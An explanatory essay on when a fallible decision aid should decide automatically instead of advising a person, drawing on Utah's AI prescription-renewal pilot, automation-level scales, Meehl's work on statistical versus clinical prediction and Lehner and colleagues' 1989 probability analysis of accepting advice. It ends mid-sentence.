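# When a fallible decision aid should decide automatically instead of advising

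## What it means to advise and what it means to act automatically

A decision aid analyzes a case and recommends a decision. Banks, hospitals, courts and airlines use decision aids, and nearly all of these aids are fallible, meaning that some of their recommendations are wrong. The same algorithm can be used to advise or to act automatically. In advisory use, a person may accept or reject the recommendation. In automatic use, the recommendation takes effect without a person approving the individual case.

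A prescription service in Utah is meant to move from advising to acting. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run an AI chatbot that handles prescription renewals for $4 each. It covers about 190 common medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chatbot asks patients about their prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription; otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor.

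The state waived some of its rules for the trial, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, and then the software works alone, calling in a clinician only when its own rules require it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the company checking a 10% sample in the middle phase. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt to the trial, as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

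An aid that is sometimes wrong can still give better decisions by acting automatically than by advising a doctor, because a doctor who can stop a bad renewal can also stop a good one. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) uses simple probability to show that a person who picks and chooses among an aid's recommendations can do worse than the aid alone or the person alone.

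### Arrangements between advice and action

Engineers usually describe the possible arrangements with a ten-level scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built it into a wider framework, and *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reprints it. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the person; at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

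Advisory use ends at level 5, where the aid acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. The person can still override the aid, meaning reject its recommendation in favour of their own decision, but only if they are paying attention and the window is long enough. At level 7, the aid acts first and then reports, so the person can correct a mistake but not prevent it. For example, a physician who finds a bad prescription renewal a week later can telephone the patient, but the patient may already have been taking the pills for six days.

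On this scale, Utah's first phase is at level 5 and the retrospective review phase is at level 7. The last phase is close to level 9, since the software's rules determine when a clinician is told about a case. It is also an example of selective automation, in which the aid decides some cases by itself and passes the others to a person. The scale has no level for selective automation because it describes how a system handles one case, and a selective system handles different cases at different levels.

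Parasuraman and colleagues applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and carrying out the decision. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. By that definition, an advisory aid has already automated the analysis, and the open question is whether to automate the decision too. Cummings reports a common criticism that such scales focus on dividing work between human and computer and neglect how the two might collaborate. The scales rank levels by the computer's authority, and do not rate level 7 as better or worse than level 5.

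### The quantities that matter

Comparing the uses takes six quantities, all of which come from the probabilities in the analysis by Lehner and colleagues.

- Aid accuracy, *a*, is the share of cases in which the aid's recommendation is right.
- Unaided accuracy, *h*, is the share of cases the person gets right without the aid.
- Accuracy after rejection, *r*, is the share of cases the person gets right after considering the advice and turning it down. It is often below *h*, because weighing the advice has used up time.
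- The acceptance rate, *q*, is the share of recommendations the person accepts.
- The letter *s* stands for the acceptance rate when the advice is right.
- The letter *f* stands for the acceptance rate when the advice is wrong.

A person whose *s* is well above their *f* has discrimination: they accept right advice more often than wrong advice. A person whose *s* equals their *f* may be careful and hard-working, but their care has no connection with whether the advice is any good. The overall acceptance rate follows from the others:

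*q* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

The formula explains why we can learn so little from *q* alone. Suppose an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. One doctor accepts 864 of the 900 right recommendations and 36 of the 100 wrong ones. A second doctor accepts 90% of each, or 810 right recommendations and 90 wrong ones. Both doctors accept 90% of all recommendations, but the second accepts two and a half times as many wrong ones.

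Utah's early results are mostly acceptance rates. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When it declined to renew, physicians thought it was right 69% of the time and overly cautious the rest. Those figures put *q* at about 85%. The published figure of 97% for renewals uses a looser standard, counting every case in which at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. At launch, Doctronic claimed that the system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026).

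None of these numbers is *a*, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who can also be wrong. The numbers also don't give *s* or *f*, which would require someone to establish independently which renewals were safe. Nonalgorithmic relays later data, covering January to September, that include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the software. Those cases suggest that the review caught some problems, but how many it missed is unknown.

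### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error: misses, which are failures to act when action was needed, and false alarms, which are actions taken when none was needed. How often each occurs depends on the aid and on the base rate, the share of cases that need action.

Suppose that 1,000 patients ask for renewals and that 50 of the requests are unsafe to grant, a base rate of 5%. "Action" here means stopping the renewal and calling a doctor. An aid that errs on one request in ten, among the safe and the unsafe alike, produces these counts:

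| | Unsafe to renew | Safe to renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid stops the renewal | 45 (right) | 95 (false alarms) | 140 |
| Aid renews | 5 (misses) | 855 (right) | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The aid is right 900 times, so *a* is 90%. Renewing everything would be right 950 times but would miss every dangerous request, so a higher *a* need not mean a better aid. In the table, 855 of the aid's 860 renewals are correct, or more than 99%, but only 45 of its 140 stops are, or about one in three. If the base rate rose to 50% and the aid stayed the same, nine in ten stops would be justified, with 450 correct stops and only 50 false alarms.

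A doctor using the aid in the table would be sensible to accept its renewals and check its refusals closely. Utah's physicians disputed 31% of the refusals and 9% of the renewals, though a disputed refusal is not necessarily a false alarm.

### Statistical rules and expert judgement

People consider letting formulas decide partly because the evidence of the past seventy years has favored formulas over experts. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. In about 20 comparisons, the rules generally did at least as well as the experts.

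In one early comparison, a formula that weighted a list of ratings predicted the results of shock therapy for psychiatric patients much better than the psychiatric staff did. It did so even though the therapy staff judged at their own meeting which patients had improved, which probably made the staff's forecasts look more accurate than they were. The ratings were vague clinical impressions of the sort psychiatrists form every day. The formula's advantage therefore came from combining the ratings the same way every time, since it can hardly have come from better information.

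Later studies showed the same pattern. In a 1996 preface to the book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl looked back on 136 studies from many fields and counted no more than 5% in which the clinician's informal method was more accurate. In the rest, the rule was at least as accurate. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had shown in 1979 that even simple sums that give every factor equal weight often out-predict experts. Lehner and colleagues also cite Dawes for the point that people are unlikely to hand responsibility to a fallible algorithm, even when they know that its record is better than theirs. That reluctance partly explains why advisory use is so often the default.

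The main objection in Meehl's day was the principle that every person is unique, so only study of the individual can justify a prediction. Gordon Allport, another American psychologist, called it a fallacy to reason from "80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend" to an 80% chance that this particular delinquent will. Allport was right that a frequency in a group does not establish what one member will do. But someone who has to make a thousand such predictions, with no further knowledge that bears on the outcome, will be right more often by following the frequencies than by departing from them.

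Everything then depends on the further knowledge, and Meehl gave the standard example. A sociologist has an equation that uses facts such as age, academic subject and introversion to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible sociologist would now disregard the equation's prediction, because the broken leg settles the matter and is so rare that nobody would have included it in the equation.

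Few reasons for overriding a rule are as good as a broken leg, and overriding it for weaker reasons can make predictions worse. Suppose the equation predicts a cinema visit on 1,000 evenings and is right on 900 of them, and broken legs account for 5 of the 100 errors. A person who overrides the equation on only those 5 evenings raises the number of correct predictions to 905. If the same person also overrides it on 40 other evenings, on hunches no better than chance, about 36 correct predictions become wrong and about 4 wrong ones become right, so the total falls to about 873. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

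Real systems still face broken-leg cases, in which a fact missing from the software should change the decision. Cummings calls optimisation algorithms brittle because they use only the measurable variables that designers chose beforehand; a route planner with no report of an accident will send drivers into it. Alan Smith, the head of Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' medical history or situation has often changed when they come back after six months. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public documents to show that the software has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Putting a doctor in charge helps with this only if the doctor has information that the software lacks, and the pilot's reviewers judged the renewals on the information that the software had gathered.

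### Three comparisons

The studies in Meehl's tradition compare *a*, the rule alone, with *h*, the person alone. They leave out the person who has the rule's advice, and questions about that person are easy to confuse with one another.

Suppose a doctor alone is right in 80% of cases, an aid alone in 90%, and the doctor with the aid in 86%. The aid improves the doctor's accuracy by six points, which is augmentation. But the aided doctor is still four points less accurate than the aid alone, so on accuracy the hospital would do better to let the aid decide. If the doctor alone were right in 90% of cases and the aid alone in 80%, with the pair still at 86%, human oversight would improve on the aid's accuracy. The hospital would still do better to switch the aid off, because the doctor would be more accurate without it.

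The more demanding comparison is between the aided person and either the person or the aid alone, whichever performs better. Complementarity means that the aided person outperforms both, which the pair in the example fails to do both times. The right comparison depends on the available options. A clinic that is certain to keep its doctors in charge only needs to know whether the aid improves their decisions. Accuracy alone justifies choosing advisory use over both automatic use and no aid only if there is complementarity.

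Even when people decide better with an aid than without one, its advice may not be the reason. Lehner and colleagues point out that most evaluations test an aid as a whole, although an aid usually displays useful information along with its recommendation. A doctor might improve just as much from seeing a patient's other medicines listed on the screen, with no recommendation at all. The agreement figures from Utah can't be used to make any of the three comparisons. That would require checking the outcomes of similar requests handled by doctors alone, by the software alone, and by doctors who could see the software's recommendation.

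## Why half-following advice can be worse than always or never following it

Paul Lehner of George Mason University presented this analysis with Theresa Mullin and Marvin Cohen at the 1989 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper under a plainer title, *A Probability Analysis of the Usefulness of Decision Aids*. *Adaptive decision aids*, a two-page companion paper, followed in November 1989.

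In the 1980s, designers of business information systems, psychologists who studied judgement and builders of expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning) were writing software that recommended decisions. They all seemed to assume that a computer that gives good advice is more useful than one that only supplies information. Lehner and colleagues doubted this. They contrasted decision aids with devices that people trust, such as an autopilot in good weather. A pilot does not reconsider each of the autopilot's corrections, but someone who knows that an aid makes mistakes will want to use some discretion, which has drawbacks.

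### The 55% example

Suppose an aid is right in 70% of cases and a person working alone is right in 60%. The person considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. After rejecting one, they have to solve the problem in whatever time remains, and are right in only 40% of those cases. With *q* for the acceptance rate, *a* for the aid's accuracy and *r* for the person's accuracy after rejecting advice, the formula is:

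accuracy with advice = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *r* = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

Over 1,000 cases, the person accepts 500 recommendations, of which 350 are right, and solves 200 of the other 500 correctly. That makes 550 correct decisions, compared with 600 if the person had never looked at the aid and 700 if they had always obeyed it.

The example assumes that the person is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice, so the accepted recommendations are right 70% of the time. It also assumes that a person who rejects the advice starts afresh and may still arrive at the aid's answer. If there were only two possible answers and rejecting one meant choosing the other, *r* would be 30%, because the rejected advice would be wrong 30% of the time, and accuracy with advice would fall to 50%.

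### Why the best policy is an extreme

The formula can also be written as *r* + *q* × (*a* − *r*), which is a straight line in *q*. In the example it climbs from 40% to 70%, and every ten points of acceptance add three points of accuracy. To get back to the 60% they started with, the person must accept a share of the advice equal to

(*h* − *r*) / (*a* − *r*) = (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.4) = 2/3

where *h* is the person's unaided accuracy. An aid that was right 90% of the time would lower this break-even point to 40%. With an aid that was right 60% of the time, the person would have to accept everything just to break even, and with a worse aid they could not break even at all.

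| Share of advice accepted | Accuracy if rejecting costs time (*r* = 40%) | Accuracy if rejecting costs nothing (*r* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% |
| A quarter | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| Half | 55% | 65% |
| Two thirds | 60% | 66.7% |
| Three quarters | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| All | 70% | 70% |

A sloping straight line is always highest at one end, and here that end is full acceptance, which amounts to automatic use. At the other end, someone who studies every recommendation and then rejects it gets 40%, while someone who never looks at the aid gets 60%. So the alternative to accepting everything is to ignore the aid before spending any time on it, and the choice between the two depends only on whether *a* or *h* is higher. Robyn Dawes had reached a similar position on statistical prediction, arguing in a talk called *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that the human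 judge should have little or no role in making the best prediction from measurable facts.

The last column of the table shows the case where rejecting advice takes no time, so *r* equals *h*. Half-following then gives 65%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the aid. If the aid were the weaker of the two, half-following would also fall between them, and the person would do better alone. Half-following can therefore be worse than both extremes only when rejecting advice takes time. Whether or not it does, half-following cannot beat the better extreme as long as considering the advice leaves the person no better at solving the problem and they cannot tell good advice from bad.

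### What it costs to consider advice

The drop from 60% to 40% was an assumption, and the real loss varies with the task. Programmers who use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, lose time because it suggests code whenever they pause, and they have to read each suggestion before accepting or rejecting it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that when programmers stopped to think about a suggestion and then accepted it, they spent about four seconds checking it beforehand, or seven on average including later checks.

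*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) derives a break-even point for such suggestions that closely resembles the one above. It is the time spent waiting for and checking a suggestion, divided by the time that accepting it saves. The time saved is the time to write the code after a rejection minus the time to edit an accepted suggestion. If waiting and checking take 6 seconds, writing takes 30 and editing takes 10, the break-even point is 6/20, or 30%. A suggestion that the programmer is less than 30% likely to accept wastes time on average, so the software should not show it. Using records from 535 programmers, the researchers estimated that Copilot could hide a quarter of its suggestions and that programmers would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones.

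Advice does not always slow people down. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 35 clinicians decide under a countdown whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical intervention. The clinicians took about as long with an aid as without one, and ran out of time on only 8 of 816 decisions. But the recommendations appeared only at the end of each case, when many of the clinicians had already made up their minds. Advice that arrives before a person has started thinking could well add more time.

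### Would people defer to a better aid?

The person in the example rejects half the advice of an aid that is more accurate than they are. Lehner and colleagues defended this as plausible by citing Dawes's point that people are reluctant to let a fallible algorithm decide.

The evidence mostly favours statistical formulas. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked 114 students to play an attorney and guess whether prospective jurors favoured letting terminally ill patients end their own lives. The students saw five facts about each juror, such as age and attendance at religious services. An equation using the same facts was right for 74% of the jurors, while students without the equation were right for 61% or 62%. Other students could click a button to see the equation's prediction, and knew roughly how accurate it was.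 They clicked for only 30% to 43% of the jurors and were right for 65%, although they could have scored 74% by copying the equation every time.

Expertise may make people less willing to defer to a decision aid. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), people picked winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award with the help of a simple rule that was right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball relied on the rule less and got fewer answers right. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula for detecting acute heart disease that physicians in one emergency room had to use during a study. Once it became optional, they used it for 2.8% of patients.

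People also resist modern AI systems when they have already formed a view. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer and was right, the person switched only 34% of the time. A second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71% of the time, which suggests the right answer was not especially hard to find.

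Chatbots are the main exception. Shaw and Nave, researchers at the Wharton business school, gave people reasoning problems and the option of asking a chatbot. In one experiment, participants consulted it on more than half of the problems, then followed over 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its incorrect ones, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

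In the 1989 example, accepting 90% of the advice would give an accuracy of 67%, close to the aid's own 70%. So accepting nearly all of an aid's advice does little harm when the aid is good, but it exposes people to the aid's errors when it is bad. Participants scored about 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way however often it erred, the chatbot would raise their scores only if it was right more than about 38% of the time. Lehner and colleagues' reply therefore applies well to formulas that users have to look up, but poorly to a fluent chatbot.

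### Does considering advice teach something?

A person who rejects a recommendation may still learn from it. For example, an expert system can show the chain of rules behind its advice, and the user may find part of the chain helpful. This raises *r* in the formula, and a large enough increase overturns the result. With *r* at 75%, half-following an aid that is right 70% of the time gives 72.5%, which beats both the aid and the unaided person.

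Lehner and colleagues answered that there is no reason to assume users learn this much from most aids. They added that any benefit would come from the information, which a designer could display without recommending anything. The arithmetic supports them, because if *r* is 75%, the best policy is to read the display and reject every recommendation, which gives an accuracy of 75%.

They then extended the argument to partial analyses, which are themselves a kind of advice. If users can always trust a partial analysis, they should accept it, and if it is fallible, the same formula applies. That is correct, but it does not make partial analyses equivalent to recommendations. A note that a child's blood pressure is abnormally low is nearly always right and takes a second to read, whereas a recommendation to give blood is harder to get right and harder to check.

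In the trauma experiment, clinicians worked with no aid, with a summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation. Compared with no aid, the summary alone multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.26, but this difference could have been chance. The summary with a recommendation multiplied the odds by 1.8, which was statistically significant. But the difference between the two kinds of aid could also have been chance, so the experiment does not show that the recommendation added anything.

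Its results do fit the straight line in another way. The researchers set the simulated recommendations to be right 75% of the time. Clinicians who worked with them were right in roughly two thirds of their decisions, compared with about 55% when they had no aid. They fell short of the recommendations partly because they had finished a third of the decisions before the recommendation appeared. In 66 other decisions, the clinician chose a wrong answer before a correct recommendation appeared, and switched to the right one in only 15.

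A recommendation may also have benefits that information alone cannot provide. One emergency physician told Mastrianni and colleagues that a recommendation that conflicted with the physician's own view was useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A list of vital signs cannot provide a conflicting recommendation. Lehner and colleagues were right that the benefit of an aid's information should not be credited to its advice, but they were too confident that designers can always separate the two.

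### Can a weaker solver grade a stronger one?

Lehner and colleagues answered the most important objection, that people accept good advice more often than bad, by saying that nobody should presume this without strong reasons. To presume it, they wrote, is to claim that the less accurate solver can outperform the more accurate one before even working on the problem.

A person who can tell good advice from bad to some extent may still not outperform the aid. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person who is right 60% of the time makes errors unrelated to the aid's. If they accept the advice only when it matches their own answer, they will accept 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. But they still end up with their own answer every time, so their accuracy stays at 60%. How well they would need to tell good advice from bad to outperform the aid is a separate calculation.

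The reply also treats solving a problem and checking a solution as the same skill. *The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) tested the two separately, using two puzzles. In one, people had to find a closed route that visited every point in a network exactly once. In the other, a strategy game, they had to find the move that guaranteed a win. Fewer than one in five people solved the hard version of either puzzle. The researchers then showed everyone a correct solution and a wrong one.

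| People who had failed to solve the puzzle | Accepted the correct solution | Accepted the wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Route puzzle | 88% | 6% |
| Strategy game | 36% | 55% |

People who could not find a route were still excellent judges of other people's routes, because anyone can check a route by tracing it. Checking a winning move requires thinking through all the opponent's possible replies, and people who had failed to find one accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. A weaker solver can therefore grade a stronger one on some problems, but it is sensible to presume otherwise when answers are as hard to check as to find.

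People want aids for many decisions whose answers nobody can check on the spot, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or how a juror feels about assisted suicide. In Sieck and Arkes's experiment, students who could consult the equation but got no feedback were right about 74% of the time when they agreed with it and about 24% of the time when they disagreed. The equation was therefore right about three quarters of the time either way, so the students' disagreement was no sign that it had made a mistake. They often disagreed without looking at its prediction, so this result tests their own judgement more than how they weighed advice.

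People in the ten datasets discriminated only a little between right and wrong advice. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Per 1,000 cases, the AI was right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in about 130. People ended up with the right answer in about 175 of these 340 cases. Always switching would have given 210 right answers, and never switching 130. This result is between the two, as the 1989 formula predicts for people who do not discriminate at all and lose no time. However, these are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice beat the AI alone.

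*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow two thirds of its recommendations. They will be right every time if they reject and correct only the wrong recommendations, but only a third of the time if they reject only correct ones. The straight line gives the value within this range for people who are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice.

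### When answers come in degrees

The model treats every decision as right or wrong, but many are just better or worse. Lehner and colleagues said that allowing for this would not substantially change their analysis. This is true when the person must take either the aid's answer or their own. The average quality of the decisions is then a weighted average of the quality of the two sources' answers, so the line stays straight.

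Numerical answers are different because a person can blend them. Suppose a shop will sell 100 coats, a model forecasts 90 and the manager forecasts 115. Choosing between the forecasts at random gives an average error of 12.5 coats. Averaging them gives 102.5, which is off by only 2.5 because one was too low and the other too high. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, a study of five business forecasting situations, found that combining model and manager beat either one alone in all five. On average, the combination explained 16% more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. The study recommends a simple rule in its title, "50% Model + 50% Manager".

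For forecasts like these, the reply fails, because going halfway towards the advice, which averages the manager's forecast with the model's, can be the best policy. The advantage shrinks if the model and the manager tend to err in the same direction. It also does not necessarily justify using the model as an adviser, since a computer can do the averaging once the manager has entered a forecast. Many decisions, such as whether a surgeon should operate, cannot be averaged.

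### What the authors concluded

Lehner and colleagues concluded that people who cannot tell when a decision aid or their own judgement is likely to fail would do better to routinely accept the aid's advice or routinely ignore it. In trials up to 1989, some aids improved decisions, others made little difference and some made decisions worse. The researchers argued that an aid that helped might do so by supplying information, or because people routinely accepted its advice. They objected to crediting the benefit to people weighing the advice case by case.

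They acknowledged that the model leaves out many subtleties of how people use aids, but found it hard to imagine a more complex model that would lead to a different conclusion. Averaged forecasts do lead to a different conclusion, as do aids that teach their users enough. In a follow-up, *An approach to predicting the usefulness of a decision aid*, Lam and Lehner (1992) proposed starting with the strategy people follow when using an aid, and deriving the formula for the combined performance of person and aid from that.

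## How well a user must tell right advice from wrong

The formula for half-following assumes that a person is as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice. Lehner and colleagues dropped that assumption in a second equation, in which a decision can be right in three ways: the person accepts right advice, rejects right advice but reaches the right answer anyway, or rejects wrong advice and solves the problem.

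accuracy with advice = *a* × *s* + *a* × (1 − *s*) × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*) × *r*₀

As before, *a* is the aid's accuracy, and *s* and *f* are the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Accuracy after rejection is now *r*₁ when the rejected advice was right and *r*₀ when it was wrong. Both are 40% in the 1989 examples.

In the earlier example, the aid is right in 70% of cases and the person is right in 60% when working alone. Suppose the person accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. Over 1,000 cases, they accept 490 of the 700 right recommendations and solve 84 of the 210 they reject. They also reject 210 of the 300 wrong recommendations and solve 84 of those. That makes 658 right decisions, or about 66%. This is better than the 60% they manage alone and the 55% they got by accepting half of all advice, but the aid would still get 70% right by deciding automatically.

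Part of the improvement comes from accepting more advice. As Lehner and colleagues noted, this user accepts 58% of it instead of half. Someone who accepted 58% of all advice at random would be right in 57.4% of cases, so the extra acceptance accounts for about two of the eleven points, and telling right advice from wrong accounts for the rest.

In their next example, the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice. Together they reach 68% accuracy, which counts as complementarity because it beats both the aid's 55% and the person's 60%. A user would have to be remarkable to recognise nine in ten of the aid's mistakes while being able to solve only six in ten of the problems. People do judge advice that well when answers are easy to check, as with the route puzzle.

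### Judging oneself instead of the aid

People may know their own limits better than they know the aid's. Lehner and colleagues' third equation describes a user who decides, before looking at any advice, whether to solve the problem alone or hand it to the aid. Write *k* for the share of cases the person keeps among those they would get right, and *m* for the share they hand over among those they would get wrong:

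accuracy = *h* × *k* + *a* × [*h* × (1 − *k*) + (1 − *h*) × *m*]

Suppose *k* and *m* are both 70%, the person's unaided accuracy *h* is 60%, and the aid's accuracy is 70%. Out of 1,000 cases, the person would get 600 right alone, and they keep 420 of these. They hand over the other 180, along with 280 of the 400 they would get wrong, and the aid gets 322 of those 460 right. Together they get 742 right, or 74.2%, which is more than either would get alone. The combination does better because the person is right in 78% of the cases they keep, while the aid would have been right in only 70% of them.

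This result is eight points higher than the 66% in the first example, though both users judge correctly 70% of the time. The whole difference arises because the 1989 example assumes that deciding whether to use the aid takes no time, whereas in the first example the time spent considering and rejecting advice cuts the person's accuracy to 40%. If rejecting advice took no time and left accuracy at 60%, the second equation would also give 74.2%. Spotting the aid's errors is therefore worth as much as spotting one's own in this example, but a person can spot their own before spending any time on the advice.

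Deciding which cases to hand over to an aid requires honest self-assessment. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on an AI when they should. Suppose an overconfident person would get 60% of 1,000 cases right, and the aid is right in 70% of whatever cases it is given. The person keeps 90% of the cases they would get right but hands over only 30% of those they would get wrong. They therefore keep 820 cases and are right in 66% of them. Overall accuracy is 66.6%, lower than the 70% they would get by handing over everything.

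### Errors corrected and errors introduced

The second equation also shows how good a user must be for advising to beat automating. Accepted advice makes no difference to the comparison, because the aid would have done the same thing by itself. Only overrides count. Subtracting the aid's own accuracy from the equation leaves two terms:

accuracy with advice − *a* = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*) × *r*₀ − *a* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*₁)

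The term before the minus sign is the share of cases in which the user corrects an error by rejecting wrong advice and getting the answer right. The term after it is the share in which the user introduces an error by rejecting right advice and getting the answer wrong. Advising beats automating when the user corrects more errors than they introduce. In the first 1989 example, the user corrected 84 errors per 1,000 cases and introduced 126. In the second, with the weaker aid, the user corrected 162 and introduced 33.

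The same condition can be written as a ratio:

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*) > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *r*₁) / *r*₀]

The left side is the rate at which the user rejects wrong advice divided by the rate at which they reject right advice. With the 70% aid and *r*₁ and *r*₀ both at 40%, this ratio has to exceed 3.5. The user in the example rejected 70% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice, a ratio of 2.3. To break even while still rejecting 70% of wrong advice, they could reject no more than 20% of right advice.

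Passing this test shows only that the user improves on the aid. A user with a poor aid must also beat their own unaided accuracy, which in the second example meant exceeding 60%, not just 55%.

### When there are only two possible answers

Many decisions have only two options, such as whether to renew a prescription. Rejecting wrong advice then always gives the right answer, and rejecting right advice always gives the wrong one, so *r*₀ is 1 and *r*₁ is 0. The condition is then that more than half of the user's overrides must be right. Because an accurate aid gives far more right advice than wrong, the user's rejection rate for wrong advice must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times their rejection rate for right advice.

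| Aid accuracy | Right and wrong recommendations per 1,000 | How many times as often the user must reject wrong advice | Right advice a user can afford to reject if they catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700 and 300 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 90% | 900 and 100 | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 990 and 10 | 99 | 0.5% |

The two doctors in the first section, who each accepted 90% of the advice of a 90% accurate aid, are on opposite sides of this threshold. The first rejected 64 of the 100 wrong recommendations (64%) and 36 of the 900 right ones (4%). This doctor was 16 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, and made 928 right decisions, compared with 900 from accepting all the advice. The second rejected 10% of each, which corrected 10 errors but introduced 90, leaving 820 right decisions.

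Users usually need to tell right advice from wrong more reliably when there are many possible answers, because someone who correctly rejects a recommendation may still not find the right answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested an AI that was right on 68.9% of items. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so people correctly answered fewer than a third of the questions the AI got wrong. If they had the same success rate after rejecting wrong advice, and if every rejection of right advice led to an error, they would have to reject wrong advice at almost eight times the rate they rejected right advice to match the AI's accuracy. With only two options, 2.2 times the rate would be enough.

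On questions where the AI had low confidence, Xu and colleagues found that showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little came from catching the AI's mistakes.

### Discernment and strictness

Users can partly control *s* and *f* by choosing how doubtful they must be before they override a recommendation. Berger and colleagues separate this choice from the ability to tell right advice from wrong, using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty. In this analysis, every recommendation leaves the user with some doubt, and wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average than right ones. The user's ability, written *d*′, is the distance between the average doubt for wrong advice and the average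 for right advice, measured in standard deviations. Their response bias is their tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality.

A user who rejects 70% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice has a *d*′ of about 1.05 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting. When there are two options, that user is right 70% of the time, however accurate the aid is. This is as good as letting an aid that is right 70% of the time decide alone, but 20 points worse than letting an aid that is right 90% of the time do so.

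The same user could do better by being stricter about when to override. If doubts follow normal distributions, the best policy with the 70% aid is to reject about 39% of its wrong advice and 9% of its right advice, which gives an accuracy of 75%. With the 90% aid, the best policy is to reject about 6% of wrong advice and 0.4% of right advice. Over 1,000 cases, that corrects six errors and introduces four, so the user would have to read all 1,000 recommendations and follow the policy exactly to gain two right decisions.

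Few people seem to be that restrained. In one of Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw its advice could have done much better just by accepting more of it. Across all ten datasets, the average rates at which people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them correspond to a *d*′ of only about 0.4. Per 1,000 cases, people kept a right answer against wrong advice about 104 times and a wrong answer against right advice about 139 times. In the datasets where the AI also explained its answers, people showed no clear overall improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

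### A theorem about overrides

Two computer scientists and a philosopher have proved a general version of the break-even condition. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider decisions with two options, in which a person answers first, sees the aid's answer and then makes a final decision. If the two disagree, one of four things can happen:

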